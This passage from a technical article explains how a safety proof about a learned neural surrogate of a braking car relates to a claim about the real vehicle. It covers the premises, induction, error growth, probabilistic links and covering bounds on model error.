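# From a Proof About a Learned Plant Model to a Safety Claim About the Physical System

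## What is proved about a learned model and what is claimed about a machine

A surrogate-based safety proof shows that a controller keeps a learned model of a machine out of dangerous states. Engineers construct such proofs with software called a verifier, for robots, vehicles and other equipment controlled by neural networks. The theorem is about the learned model. To conclude that the machine itself is safe, one must also assume that the model tracks the machine closely enough, that the sensors and actuators behave roughly as the proof supposes, and that neither the timing nor the computer's rounding invalidates the argument.

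### The loop and its parts

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled. For a car that has to stop short of an obstacle, the plant is the car and its brakes. Sensors take measurements, the controller uses them to choose a command, the plant responds, and the cycle repeats. Together, the controller, plant, sensors and actuators form a closed loop. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) use the term "neural feedback loop" for a closed loop whose controller is a neural network.

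A digital controller usually acts at fixed intervals and holds each command until the next. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, express this as a differential equation for the plant in which the command stays constant over each control step. Researchers have many ways to bound a neural network's output over a given range of inputs. In a control loop, though, each output affects the next input, so any slack in the output bounds carries over into the range of inputs at the next step.

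A car braking for a stopped obstacle is about the smallest example that has all these parts. Its state consists of two numbers, the distance d to the obstacle in meters and the speed v in meters per second. Every 0.05 seconds the controller picks a brake command u between 0 and 1, and one step of the plant is

next d = d − 0.05 v

next v = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

with the car staying put once v reaches 0. Off the brake, the car loses 2.53 m/s every second; at full braking it loses 7.93. The constants come from an emergency-braking benchmark that Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, introduced. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, read both numbers off the plant layer of the released model.

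The benchmark starts the car anywhere up to 60 m from the obstacle, at any speed up to 30 m/s, and follows it for 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. That is just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to come to rest without braking. Under these equations, every car therefore stops within the horizon, and safety depends only on where it stops. The unsafe set is every state with d at or below 0. Some starts lead there however the car is controlled, since a car starting at 30 m/s travels 57.5 m even with full braking at every step.

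### Why anyone would replace the equations

Akinwande and colleagues keep these two equations and use a learned model for the camera. Suppose instead, for illustration, that nobody has the equations. An engineer records d, v and u over many drives, along with the values of d and v one step later, and trains a neural network to predict those later values from the earlier three. That network is a surrogate, meaning that it stands in for the plant's dynamics.

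There seems to be little reason to learn a model of a plant this simple. Engineers usually learn a model because they have no usable equations. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) learn the dynamics of a T-shaped block that a robot pushes around, one of the robotics settings where they consider analytical modeling infeasible. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) say that models derived from physics get harder to write as machines grow more complex, and that they often miss differences between components and the effects of the environment.

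The other reason to learn a model is that the system may be a black box. A carmaker, for example, may buy its hydraulic unit from a supplier that doesn't disclose the internals. Lützow and colleagues treat the hydraulic unit on a brake test bench as a black box. They train a network on recorded pressures and then put an uncertainty set around its predictions. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) builds a network or a decision tree to approximate a system that the analyst has only as an executable, and then searches the approximation for violations of the safety requirement. Relying on a surrogate is safer in this search than in a proof, because an engineer can check a suspected violation by replaying it on the original system, but no single run can confirm that violations are impossible.

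Modeling the plant as a network is also convenient because the techniques for bounding networks then apply to the whole loop. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) train a recurrent network with four memory units to imitate two carts joined by springs and dampers, whose equations they already know. A second network with eight units imitates the controller. They stack the two into one network and compute which states it can reach over five time steps. The result is exact for the stacked network, but the method assumes that the first network approximates the carts and does not quantify how well.

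How often a neural network can adequately model a physical system is an empirical question. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024), Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik train controllers together with safety proofs for neural dynamics. They concede that such dynamics are not universal but argue that they approximate a broad range of practical systems well enough. That may be a good reason to study neural dynamics, but it doesn't settle whether a particular network matches a particular car.

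### Pushing a box of states through two networks

Testing runs the closed loop from one starting state at a time, while a verifier handles infinitely many at once by working with sets. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time if it starts in a given set of states. The reachable sets over the whole horizon make up the reachable tube. Everett and colleagues define the reachable set at time 0 as the starting set, and get each later set by applying one step of the closed loop to every state in the previous one.

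Computing these sets exactly is rarely practical with neural networks in the loop, so verifiers usually compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true reachable set.

For the braking car, take all starts with d between 30 and 30.6 and v between 15 and 15.3, which is one cell of the 100-by-100 grid that Akinwande and colleagues lay over the starting states. To keep the arithmetic short, let the surrogate have learned the two equations perfectly. One round of the verifier then goes like this:

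1. Bound the controller. The verifier computes limits on the controller network's output over the whole box. A common technique, CROWN, encloses the network between two linear functions that hold everywhere in the box. Suppose the limits come out as u between 0.6 and 0.7.
2. Bound the surrogate. The verifier feeds in the box of states and the range of u, and gets limits on the next state: d between 29.235 and 29.85, v between about 14.68 and 15.01.
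3. Compare with the unsafe set. The smallest possible d is far above 0, so this step passes.
4. Use the new box as the starting box for the next step.

If the limits on u stayed at 0.6 and 0.7, the upper limit on speed would reach 0 after 54 steps, with the lower limit on distance still at 9.3 m. The verifier would then mark the cell as safe.

The box after the first step contains states that no car in the example could reach. It includes the lowest d paired with a speed of 14.68 m/s, but reaching that d requires a start at 15.3 m/s, and a car that starts at 15.3 can't slow to 14.68 in one step. The verifier carries these impossible combinations forward, and the excess tends to build up. Zhang and colleagues report that estimates become loose after a few control steps when a tool bounds the controller and the plant separately. Everett and colleagues reduce the excess by tracking which command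 goes with which measurement. Shen and Chou also alternate between the controller and the dynamics, but they pass linear relations between the two steps instead of intervals alone.

A loose over-approximation is still sound, but it can keep the verifier from reaching a conclusion. If the over-approximation touches the unsafe set, the loop may be unsafe or the over-approximation may be too big, and the verifier has to split the box or try a sharper method. Most methods run the sets forward in time, according to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), though some start from the unsafe states and work backward. A forward method ends by checking that the reachable set and the unsafe set have no point in common at any step, which is the test Lützow and colleagues give. A backward method computes a set containing every state that can lead to the unsafe set and checks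 that none of the starting states is in it.

### Two sentences that look alike

Here is what the verifier has proved about that cell, followed by what a safety engineer would like to assert. The words that differ are in bold.

At each step, the surrogate receives the command that the controller computes in exact arithmetic from the current d and v. The proof establishes that, from every start with d between 30 and 30.6 and v between 15 and 15.3, the surrogate keeps d above 0 at every step until v is 0.

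The claim about the machine is that if the car starts with distance d between 30 and 30.6 and speed v between 15 and 15.3, d stays above 0 at every moment until v is 0. In this claim, the controller uses rounded arithmetic to compute the brake force from measured values of d and v.

The two sentences also differ in the meaning of an unmarked term, d, which is a coordinate that a network computes in the first sentence and the distance along the road between a bumper and an obstacle in the second.

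Published theorems are usually about the learned model. Zhang and Xu's safety result covers all trajectories of the closed-loop recurrent network from the starting set, over a fixed number of steps. Shen and Chou write that "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics", and suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model's error in practice. They also ran their planner on a real robot arm, in a test they describe as qualitative. The test shows that the planner can run at useful speed on hardware, but not how often the real block stayed inside the computed sets. Akinwande and colleagues replace the camera with a surrogate, so their guarantee transfers to the real system only to the extent that the surrogate matches the camera.

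Some papers set out to make a claim about the physical system itself. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) poses its problem in terms of the true dynamics, which the controller's designer doesn't know. To relate a network trained on recorded transitions to those dynamics, the paper assumes that one can estimate a bounded set of corrections and that, at any state, some correction in the set brings the network closer to the truth. As worded, this assumption is too weak to extend a proof about the network to the physical system, since a corrected prediction can be closer and still be wrong. But the paper states the assumption explicitly, so readers can dispute it.

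### The premise in between

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of 104 papers, names the two sentences and formally defines the connection between them. Its definitions use four variables. In the braking example, w is the real system, which is this particular car. The environment e is the road, the weather and whatever else the car meets in operation. The model m is the surrogate in a loop with the controller network, and x is the offline artifacts, such as the driving logs and the trained weights.

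An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property that is either true or false of a model and its artifacts. A verifier can establish it without reference to any physical system. An operational guarantee, G, is a falsifiable statement about a real system in its environment. An assumption, A, is a condition on all four ingredients together, and it has to be possible both for it to hold and for it to fail. Li and colleagues join the three in one implication:

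(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model and its artifacts satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the whole configuration satisfies the assumption, then the real system in its environment satisfies the operational guarantee. One such assumption is that the operational data follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model.

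This formula is an implication in one direction only. If A fails, the car may still stop in time on every occasion, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it. The formula also puts very little restriction on A. "This car never hits the obstacle" qualifies as an assumption because it can hold or fail, and it makes the implication true without any help from the proof. A useful A has to be something an engineer can check without already knowing that the car is safe, and it has to be strong enough to prove the implication, which for a loop like this one takes an induction over the time steps.

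For a surrogate proof, A divides into premises, or links. The bold words in the two sentences show where each link belongs. The links fall into five families.

| Family | In the proof | In the claim | What has to hold for the braking car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | the surrogate | the car | The car's next d and v lie within a stated distance of the surrogate's prediction |
| Sensing | current d and v | measured d and v | The readings are off by no more than a stated amount |
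| Actuation | command | brake force | The brakes deliver what u asks for, within a stated error and delay |
| Timing | step | moment | The controller acts every 0.05 s, and no collision happens between samples |
| Arithmetic | exact | rounded | Rounding can't overturn the verifier's verdict or shift the controller's command by more than a stated amount |

Li and colleagues sort the assumptions they found under fourteen tags. The first four families closely match the tags for model validity, sensing, actuation feasibility and timing, but arithmetic has no tag of its own.

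The boundaries between the families depend on how the engineer built the surrogate. The driving logs in the example record the command u but not the force at the wheels, so the network has learned the brakes and the car body as a single system. The model therefore already includes some of the brakes' lag, and counting it again under actuation would make the analysis needlessly pessimistic. If the car later gets new brake pads, the logs no longer describe its brakes, and the change has to be counted in one family or the other. Similarly, a network trained on measured distances predicts measured distances, so a constant offset in the range sensor would not show up as an error in training or in any test against the same logs.

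## The full argument, premise by premise

To use the links in a proof, an engineer must turn each one into a set the verifier can compute with. Let s_k be the plant's true state at sample k (for the car, its distance and speed). The controller π receives an estimate r_k of that state and issues the command u_k = π(r_k). The brakes apply an input b_k, which may differ from u_k. The surrogate N takes a state and an applied input and predicts the state one control period later.

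The allowances are three sets. V contains every error the estimate may have, and A contains every error the applied input may have. E contains every one-step error, which is the difference between the plant's next sampled state and the surrogate's prediction of it. The engineer claims the bound E only on a set D of states and inputs, the domain of validity.

The verifier computes a tube T_0, T_1, …, T_K and, for each step, a set B_k of applied inputs. The argument has seven premises:

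1. Start: s_0 is in T_0.
2. Sensing: r_k − s_k is in V at every step.
3. Actuation: b_k − u_k is in A at every step.
4. Model: for every state s and input b in D, the plant's next state minus N(s, b) is in E.
5. Domain: every pair of a state in T_k and an input in B_k lies in D, for every k below K.
6. Computation: B_k contains π(s + p) + q for every s in T_k, p in V and q in A. T_{k+1} contains N(s, b) + z for every s in T_k, b in B_k and z in E.
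7. Between samples: if the plant starts a control period in T_k and receives an input in B_k, it passes through no unsafe state before the next sample.

The first six premises imply that s_k is in T_k for every k from 0 to K. The seventh extends safety from the samples to every moment of the run.

### The proof

The proof is by induction on k. By the start premise, s_0 is in T_0. Suppose that s_k is in T_k. By the sensing premise, r_k is s_k plus some error in V, and by the actuation premise, b_k is π(r_k) plus some error in A. B_k contains every such input, so b_k is in B_k. By the domain premise, the pair (s_k, b_k) is then in D, so the model premise applies and the plant's next state, s_{k+1}, is N(s_k, b_k) plus some error in E. T_{k+1} contains every such state, so s_{k+1} is in T_{k+1}.

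The argument doesn't require N or π to be a neural network. It works by treating an unknown but bounded error as a disturbance and making the tube cover every value the error could take. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) states that if a network stays within ε of the dynamics everywhere in a region, then every trajectory of the dynamics is also a trajectory of the network with a disturbance of size at most ε added at each step. The paper's equation requires the state to stay in the region, and this condition is the domain premise.

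As with any over-approximation, a failed check doesn't show that the plant is unsafe. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) makes this point for networks with an error bound.

The allowances reduce the safety margin. In the cell with d between 30 and 30.6 and v between 15 and 15.3, the margin was 9.3 m without them. Suppose V widens the limits on the command from 0.6–0.7 to 0.58–0.72, A is ±0.05, and E is ±0.01 m in distance and ±0.02 m/s in speed. The applied input then lies between 0.53 and 0.77, and in the worst case the car takes 62 steps to stop instead of 54. The lower limit on distance is now 5.5 m, so the cell still passes, but with 3.8 m less margin.

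The model premise is stronger than safety requires. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls a weaker property, reachset conformance, necessary and sufficient for transferring safety. This property requires only that the model's reachable outputs contain the real system's outputs at each time. One-step bounds give a stronger property, since Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that a model whose one-step sets contain every recorded transition can reproduce each recorded run from beginning to end. A surrogate can therefore fail the model premise somewhere in D and still have a tube that contains the car, though the induction would no longer prove this.

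A finite tube also does not cover step K + 1. This hardly matters for the braking car, because it stops, but it matters for cruise control, where Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that safety must not depend on the length of the trip. The same induction works without a horizon if a single set S, called an invariant, replaces the whole tube. S must contain the start, lie inside D together with its inputs, and contain every state reachable from S in one step, allowances included. Teuber and colleagues start from a control strategy already proved safe with an invariant, then verify that the neural controller picks only actions the strategy permits at every state in the invariant. Their theorem still assumes a sound network verifier and a correct plant model.

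### Dropping one premise at a time

The start premise concerns the true state, and it is easy to check the measured state by mistake. If an onboard program uses the speedometer to decide whether the car is in the verified cell, a reading of 15.3 m/s may come from a true speed of 15.6 m/s. T_0 therefore has to be wider than the cell by the sensing error.

Without the sensing premise, the command can be any value the network can output. If the range sensor reports 60 m when the obstacle is 30 m away, the network may not brake at all, and a car at 15.3 m/s then needs more than 46 m to stop.

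Worn brakes give a milder failure. Suppose they deliver half of a command of 0.6. The car stops with about 1.4 m left, which is outside the tube because the tube's lower limit was 5.5 m. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false in this case. The car still avoids a collision, but the proof did not guarantee that it would.

The model and domain premises fail together more often than separately. Suppose the training logs contain no driving within 10 m of an obstacle, so the engineer claims the error bound only for d above 10 m. The physics of braking doesn't depend on d, but the network takes d as an input and may predict anything when d is below 10 m. The tube in the example goes down to 5.5 m, so it leaves D before the car has stopped.

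The computation premise rules out a tube drawn around a thousand simulated runs, since the next run may fall outside it. A subtler requirement, from *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, is that the verification algorithm must over-approximate at least as much as the algorithm that established conformance. If an engineer accepted a model because the measurements fell inside a loosely computed set, the model's exact reachable set may miss some of those measurements. A tighter verifier could then correctly compute a smaller set that excludes behavior the plant has already shown.

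As long as the braking car never rolls backward, its distance d never increases, so if d is above 0 at one sample, it was above 0 at every earlier moment. The car therefore can't be unsafe between two samples at which it is safe, whereas a drone could fly through a thin wall between samples and be clear of it at both.

### Why the argument isn't circular

The verifier uses the error bound to compute the tube, but the bound has to hold everywhere the tube goes, so the argument looks circular.

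The argument isn't circular, because the engineer fixes D and E before computing any tube, and the evidence that E is large enough on D doesn't depend on the tube. The verifier then calculates the tube that would follow if E were correct, without assuming that it is, and checks whether the tube stayed inside D. At step k, the proof needs the bound only at the pair (s_k, b_k). This pair is in D because of facts about the tube up to step k, and that part of the tube relies on the bound only at earlier steps.

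If T_40 is the first set that extends outside D, the inclusion holds through step 40, but the argument does not establish it for later steps. The engineer can enlarge D, but a larger D usually needs a larger E, which widens the tube. The wider tube may extend outside the larger D as well, so repeated enlargement is not guaranteed to produce a D that contains the tube.

The uncertainty-set method of Lützow and colleagues is circular in the same way. It uses recorded runs to size the sets of disturbances around a given model. Some of those sets must offset the error of linearizing the model, but the size of that error depends on the reachable sets, which depend on the disturbances. Their proof also works forward in time. At step 0, the reachable set is just the measured initial state. If the measured state has stayed inside the reachable sets up to step k, the disturbances there are large enough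 to reproduce the next transition, so the next measured state is inside too. Software verification has similar circular rules, in which each component's guarantee assumes the guarantees of the others. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), a work on computer networks, notes that researchers have proved such rules sound by induction over time, and traces one such proof to a 1981 paper by Misra and Chandy.

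Within a single continuous-time step there is no earlier sample to start from, so the proof needs a different argument. Shen and Chou approximate the motion over a short interval by a polynomial plus a remainder. Their tool picks a candidate interval for the remainder, integrates once with it included, and accepts it only if the resulting remainder fits inside the candidate. Otherwise the tool enlarges the candidate and repeats the check.

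### Why a margin afterward is not the same thing

The surrogate's predictions are accurate to a centimeter over one step, not over the whole stop. That accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the car is safe, even if the surrogate, verified with no allowances, stops with 9.3 m to spare.

To see how errors grow, leave out sensing and actuation errors for now and write g(s) = N(s, π(s)) for one step of the surrogate in closed loop. Suppose that g has Lipschitz constant L, which means that it maps two states a distance δ apart to states at most Lδ apart. Run the surrogate and the plant from the same start. If the gap after k steps is δ_k, then the plant's next state differs from g(s_k) by at most the one-step error e, and g(s_k) differs from the surrogate's own next state by at most Lδ_k. So

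δ_{k+1} ≤ L δ_k + e

Starting from δ_0 = 0 and applying this k times gives

δ_k ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = e (L^k − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply ke when L is 1. With e = 0.01 the bound comes to:

| L | After 100 steps | After 238 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.38 |
| 1.05 | 26.1 | about 22,000 |

The last column is the full horizon of the braking benchmark. For L below 1, the gap never exceeds e / (1 − L), which is 0.2 in the first row. For L above 1, the gap grows exponentially, and a more accurate surrogate helps little. At L = 1.05, cutting e by a factor of ten extends the usable horizon by fewer than 50 steps.

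Sensing and actuation errors enter the same recursion. If the estimate is off by at most p and the applied input by at most q, e becomes e + L_b (q + L_π p), where L_b is the Lipschitz constant of the surrogate with respect to its input and L_π is that of the controller. A controller that reacts sharply to small changes in its reading therefore amplifies sensor error and can also raise L.

*SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) derives the same sum for a robot trajectory planner that relies on a learned model. The derivation applies one fixed sequence of actions to both the model and the true system, so L is the constant of the model alone and feedback cannot correct errors. For the braking car's equations, that constant is 1.05 if the gap is the larger of the distance gap in meters and the speed gap in meters per second. The formula then bounds the gap at 26 after 100 steps.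 For a car that is still rolling, bounding the two gaps separately gives much smaller limits after 100 steps, at most 1 m/s for speed and 3.5 m for distance.

The formula is more useful as a warning about error growth than as a tool, because it assumes that the error grows in the worst direction at every step. A tube that tracks distance and speed separately avoids that assumption. Feedback can help further, since a controller that brakes harder when the car is too close pulls the plant back toward the predicted path, and L can then fall below 1 in a suitably weighted norm.

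A margin is valid if it grows with k according to the recursion and if the error bound and the Lipschitz bound both hold throughout the nominal tube widened by δ_k. This is a coarse version of the tube with allowances. A fixed margin chosen by feel isn't justified in this way, because the verifier has checked the controller only at states that the nominal surrogate visits. Suppose the network brakes properly at those states but releases the brake at some states slightly closer to the obstacle, and model error carries the real car into them. The nominal proof still succeeds, but the fixed margin doesn't account for a car that isn't braking.

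Huang and colleagues propose tightening the safety condition in proportion to the accumulated gap, or shrinking the permitted region. They report that their planner satisfied its constraints in experiments without extra shrinking. When they injected noise into a learned model of a maze, the planner tolerated moderate amounts, but noise equal to 10 to 40 percent of a grid movement led to jittery trajectories and eventually to constraint violations. Good results at one level of model error are therefore weak evidence about results at higher levels.

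### When premises hold only with some probability

The theorem applies only if all its premises hold, and the evidence for some of them will be statistical. Suppose each of the five families of links (model, sensing, actuation, timing and arithmetic) holds over a whole drive with probability at least 0.99. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, which is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. All five therefore hold with probability at least 0.95, however the failures are related.

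Independence would barely improve the figure, since 0.99 to the fifth power is 0.951. In the worst case, no two links ever fail on the same drive. Heavy rain that impairs both the range sensor and the tires makes failures overlap, which raises the chance that all five links hold if each link's probability of failure stays the same.

Whether 0.99 applies to a whole drive or to a single step matters much more. If the model bound holds with probability 0.99 at each step, the union bound guarantees only a 0.46 probability that it holds at all 54 steps of the first braking example, and it guarantees nothing over 100 steps. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) makes the more useful kind of statement, which covers a whole run. It combines a learned dynamics network with statistically calibrated error sets and checks, at a confidence level chosen in advance, whether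 the system is likely to stay in the safe set over the entire horizon.

One link can use up most of the allowance for failure. In a pendulum example, Lützow and colleagues calculate that 500 recorded runs support a model that covers a new run with probability at least 0.95. If four other links each hold with probability at least 0.99, the failure probabilities add up to at most 0.09, so the whole argument holds with probability at least 0.91. Raising the model's figure to 0.98 takes about 1,160 runs. Their coverage figures also have a chance of less than one in a million of being wrong because the recorded runs were too unrepresentative. If several links have such a chance, those chances are added separately.

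Some links don't fit this scheme well. A rounding bug in the verifier either affects this proof or it doesn't, and more driving won't average it out. A figure of 0.99 for the arithmetic link is an engineer's degree of confidence in the software, whereas 0.99 for the sensor may be a frequency over drives. One can add them, but the total is partly a degree of belief and shouldn't be read as a crash rate.

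### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

An implication with an impossible premise is always true. If no car could satisfy all the premises together, the theorem would still hold, but we could not use it to conclude anything about any car.

This can happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a badly trained surrogate predicts that full braking reduces speed by 0.5 m/s in one step, and E allows an error of 0.02 m/s. The engineer adds a sensible premise from physics, that the car can't decelerate faster than 7.93 m/s², or about 0.40 m/s per step. Each premise confines the next speed to a range, and the verifier can validly intersect the two. Under full braking the ranges don't overlap, so the intersection is empty. It therefore contains no unsafe states, and the check passes.

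*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) studies less obvious cases. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that mix software with continuous motion, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in it. Models in this language express assumptions about the environment as tests, and the analysis excludes any run that fails a test.

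Their example is a car that must stop for an obstacle. The model assumes that the obstacle is always at least one braking distance ahead, which seems fair, because no controller could cope with an obstacle that appears right in front of the bumper. The controller checks once per second whether accelerating at the maximum rate would take the car past the obstacle before the next check. The car starts at rest, 1 m from the obstacle, with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and a request for 1.8 m/s². Maximum acceleration would carry the car exactly 1 m, to the obstacle but not past it, so the controller allows the request. One second later the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, but it needs 0.54 m to stop when braking at 3 m/s².

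That should be a crash, but the prover certifies the model as safe. The next round applies the assumption again, which discards every run in which the obstacle stays put and leaves only those in which it has moved out of the way. In the terms used above, the modeler has applied the start premise again at every step. Many runs still survive, so the assumptions don't contradict each other, and checking that at least one run satisfies them all would not reveal the error.

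Selvaraj and colleagues add a condition that does catch it. From every state the invariant permits, the obstacle must be allowed to stay where it is. The faulty controller can't both satisfy this condition and keep the invariant. A corrected controller, which also accounts for the distance needed to brake after accelerating, can do both.

In their other example, the model assumes that the ordinary driving software never requests an acceleration that would carry the car farther than its braking distance in one period. With that assumption, the proof succeeds whatever the safety controller does, even though the controller is still faulty. The way to detect this problem is to delete the controller from the model and try to prove safety again. If the proof still succeeds, it didn't depend on the controller.

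A surrogate proof can contain the same mistake. The braking example took limits of 0.6 and 0.7 on the command as given, where a real verifier would compute them from the network. An engineer who instead writes them down as an assumption about the brakes has proved only that a car braking at 0.6 or harder stops in time, so the proof would succeed with any network. Rerunning it with a network that never brakes would expose this. A recorded drive is a good check for contradictions among the premises. If its states and inputs satisfy every premise and stay inside the tube, the premises are at least compatible with one another, although the moving-obstacle example shows how much can still be wrong.

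## Bounding the error of the learned model

The model premise requires the plant's next state to differ from the surrogate's prediction by an amount in E, for every state and input in the domain D. Let f be the plant's true one-step map, and replace the set E by a single number e to keep the notation short. The premise then reads

‖f(s, b) − N(s, b)‖ ≤ e for every (s, b) in D

The error bound is hard to establish because it must hold at every point in D. D contains infinitely many points, and an engineer can measure the plant at only finitely many of them. If the bound fails at even one point that the car can reach, the induction no longer holds.

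### Why a low test loss isn't enough

Engineers usually judge a learned model by its test loss, the average squared error on recorded transitions held back from training. This average gives very little weight to rare kinds of driving.

Suppose the real car's brakes fade at high speed, so that full braking above 25 m/s slows the car by only 0.20 m/s per step instead of 0.40. Only one recorded transition in a thousand comes from this region, and the surrogate did not learn this effect. Its speed prediction is off by 0.20 m/s there and by 0.001 m/s everywhere else. The average error is then 0.0012 m/s and the root-mean-square error is 0.0064 m/s, both within the allowance of 0.02 m/s used earlier, but the worst error is ten times that allowance.

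When a car starts 60 m from the obstacle at 30 m/s and brakes fully, the surrogate predicts that it will stop after 57.5 m. The real car needs 25 steps instead of 13 to slow to 25 m/s, travels about 17 m farther and hits the obstacle. A bigger test set from the same kind of driving would give the same low average error, but a list of the largest individual errors would reveal the problem.

Mathiesen and colleagues found a real case of this kind. They trained a network to predict the next 50 states of a small nonlinear system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. Their verifier had the system's equations and could search the whole domain. It certified an error of at most 0.1 on 99.03 percent of the domain, but found 29 counterexamples where the error was larger.

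Accurate long rollouts don't bound the surrogate's error either. In a rollout, the surrogate runs on its own predictions for many steps, and the engineer compares the result with a recorded run. Errors can cancel during the rollout. A surrogate that overestimates braking at high speed and underestimates it at low speed may predict the right stopping point from 30 m/s but the wrong one from 15 m/s. Rollouts also test the model only near states that the recorded runs visited. In *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026), the bound on a predicted trajectory's drift depends on the model's error along the true system's path, so errors elsewhere don't show up in the rollout.

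Shen and Chou train their dynamics network on multi-step predictions and weight the later steps more heavily. They also penalize the width of the computed reachable tube, which made the tubes much narrower but the predictions slightly less accurate. Narrower tubes make a model easier to verify, but tube width is a poor measure of accuracy, because a model that sent every state to the same point would have the narrowest tubes.

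Guarantees from learning theory mostly concern averages too. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026), which deals with networks that estimate a system's state from its measurements, notes that such guarantees typically bound the expected error under some distribution, not the worst error over a set. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives a good reason for this. It proves that when the target function may be any network of a certain architecture, the number of samples any training method needs to guarantee a given accuracy at every input grows exponentially with both the input dimension and the depth of the architecture.

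*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that if we know only that neural networks approximate the target well, achieving a worst-case error of ε in d dimensions takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples. In six dimensions, halving the error multiplies this lower bound by 64. These results concern guarantees for a whole class of functions, so a particular surrogate may be far more accurate than anyone can show from its training data.

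### The covering bound

To bound the model's error everywhere from finitely many measurements, an engineer has to assume something about how the plant behaves between them. Engineers usually assume a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the plant's response can change. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2024) proves a bound of this type for networks that predict a state's rate of change, and the same argument works for one-step predictions.

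Let K be the plant's Lipschitz constant and γ the surrogate's. Take any point z in D, meaning a state together with an input, and suppose the nearest sample z_i is at most r away. Between the plant's response at z and the surrogate's prediction at z there are three gaps:

1. The plant's response at z differs from its response at z_i by at most K r.
2. At z_i, the plant and the surrogate differ by the measured residual e_i.
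3. The surrogate's prediction at z_i differs from its prediction at z by at most γ r.

Adding these up gives

worst error on D ≤ largest e_i + (K + γ) r

The number of samples needed for a given bound grows quickly as dimensions are added. With six variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and distance measured by the largest gap along any axis, a grid with a radius of 0.05 needs 10 points per axis, or a million in all. If K and γ sum to 4, the bound is the largest residual plus 0.2, so even a surrogate that fits all million samples perfectly has a bound of 0.2, a fifth of a variable's range. Reducing 0.2 to 0.02 takes 100 points per axis, or a trillion samples.

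Wei and colleagues calculated the bound for three simulated systems, using 120,000 to 200,000 data points for each. They compared ordinary networks with networks whose architecture caps γ. The figures below are averages over four training runs.

| System | Test mean squared error, both kinds | Worst-case bound, ordinary | Worst-case bound, capped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, two states | 0.0054 | 2.36 | 0.51 |
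| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.0027 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Friction in a two-link robot arm | 0.0027 | 4.11 | 0.83 |

The two kinds of network have almost identical test errors, probably because noise in the data sets a floor for both. But on the linear system, the ordinary network's error bound is more than four times as large as the capped network's, because the best available upper bound on its Lipschitz constant was about 19, against 2 for the capped network. Even the capped network's error bound of 0.51 is about seven times its typical error of 0.07. Some of that gap may be real error in a corner of the domain and some is slack in the argument, but we can't tell from the bound how much each contributes.

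One way to tighten the bound is to use the Lipschitz constant of the error f − N itself, as Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) do in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*. This constant is never larger than K + γ, and it is much smaller if the surrogate's slopes resemble the plant's. In their one-dimensional illustration, the constant is 0.19, every point is within 0.36 of a sample, and the largest training error is 0.116, so the bound is 0.186.

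Knowing which variables matter helps even more. While the braking car is rolling, its change in distance over a step depends only on v, with a slope of 0.05, and its change in speed depends only on u, with a slope of 0.27. An engineer who knew this would nearly have the car's equations already. With a surrogate built to the same limits, that engineer could keep the (K + γ) r part within 0.01 m and 0.02 m/s by sampling 150 speeds and 14 brake commands, or 2,100 points.

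### The plant's constant, noise and hidden states

Software can compute an upper limit on γ from the surrogate's weights. The plant has no weights, so K is an assumption, and the bound depends on it. Wei and colleagues estimate K from the slopes between recorded points, which they assume are dense enough. But with noise-free data, the steepest recorded slope is a lower limit on K, and the covering argument needs an upper limit. For example, if the wheels lock above a certain brake command on a wet road, the braking force drops over a tiny range of u. The slope between two samples on either side of that range will be less steep than the drop itself.

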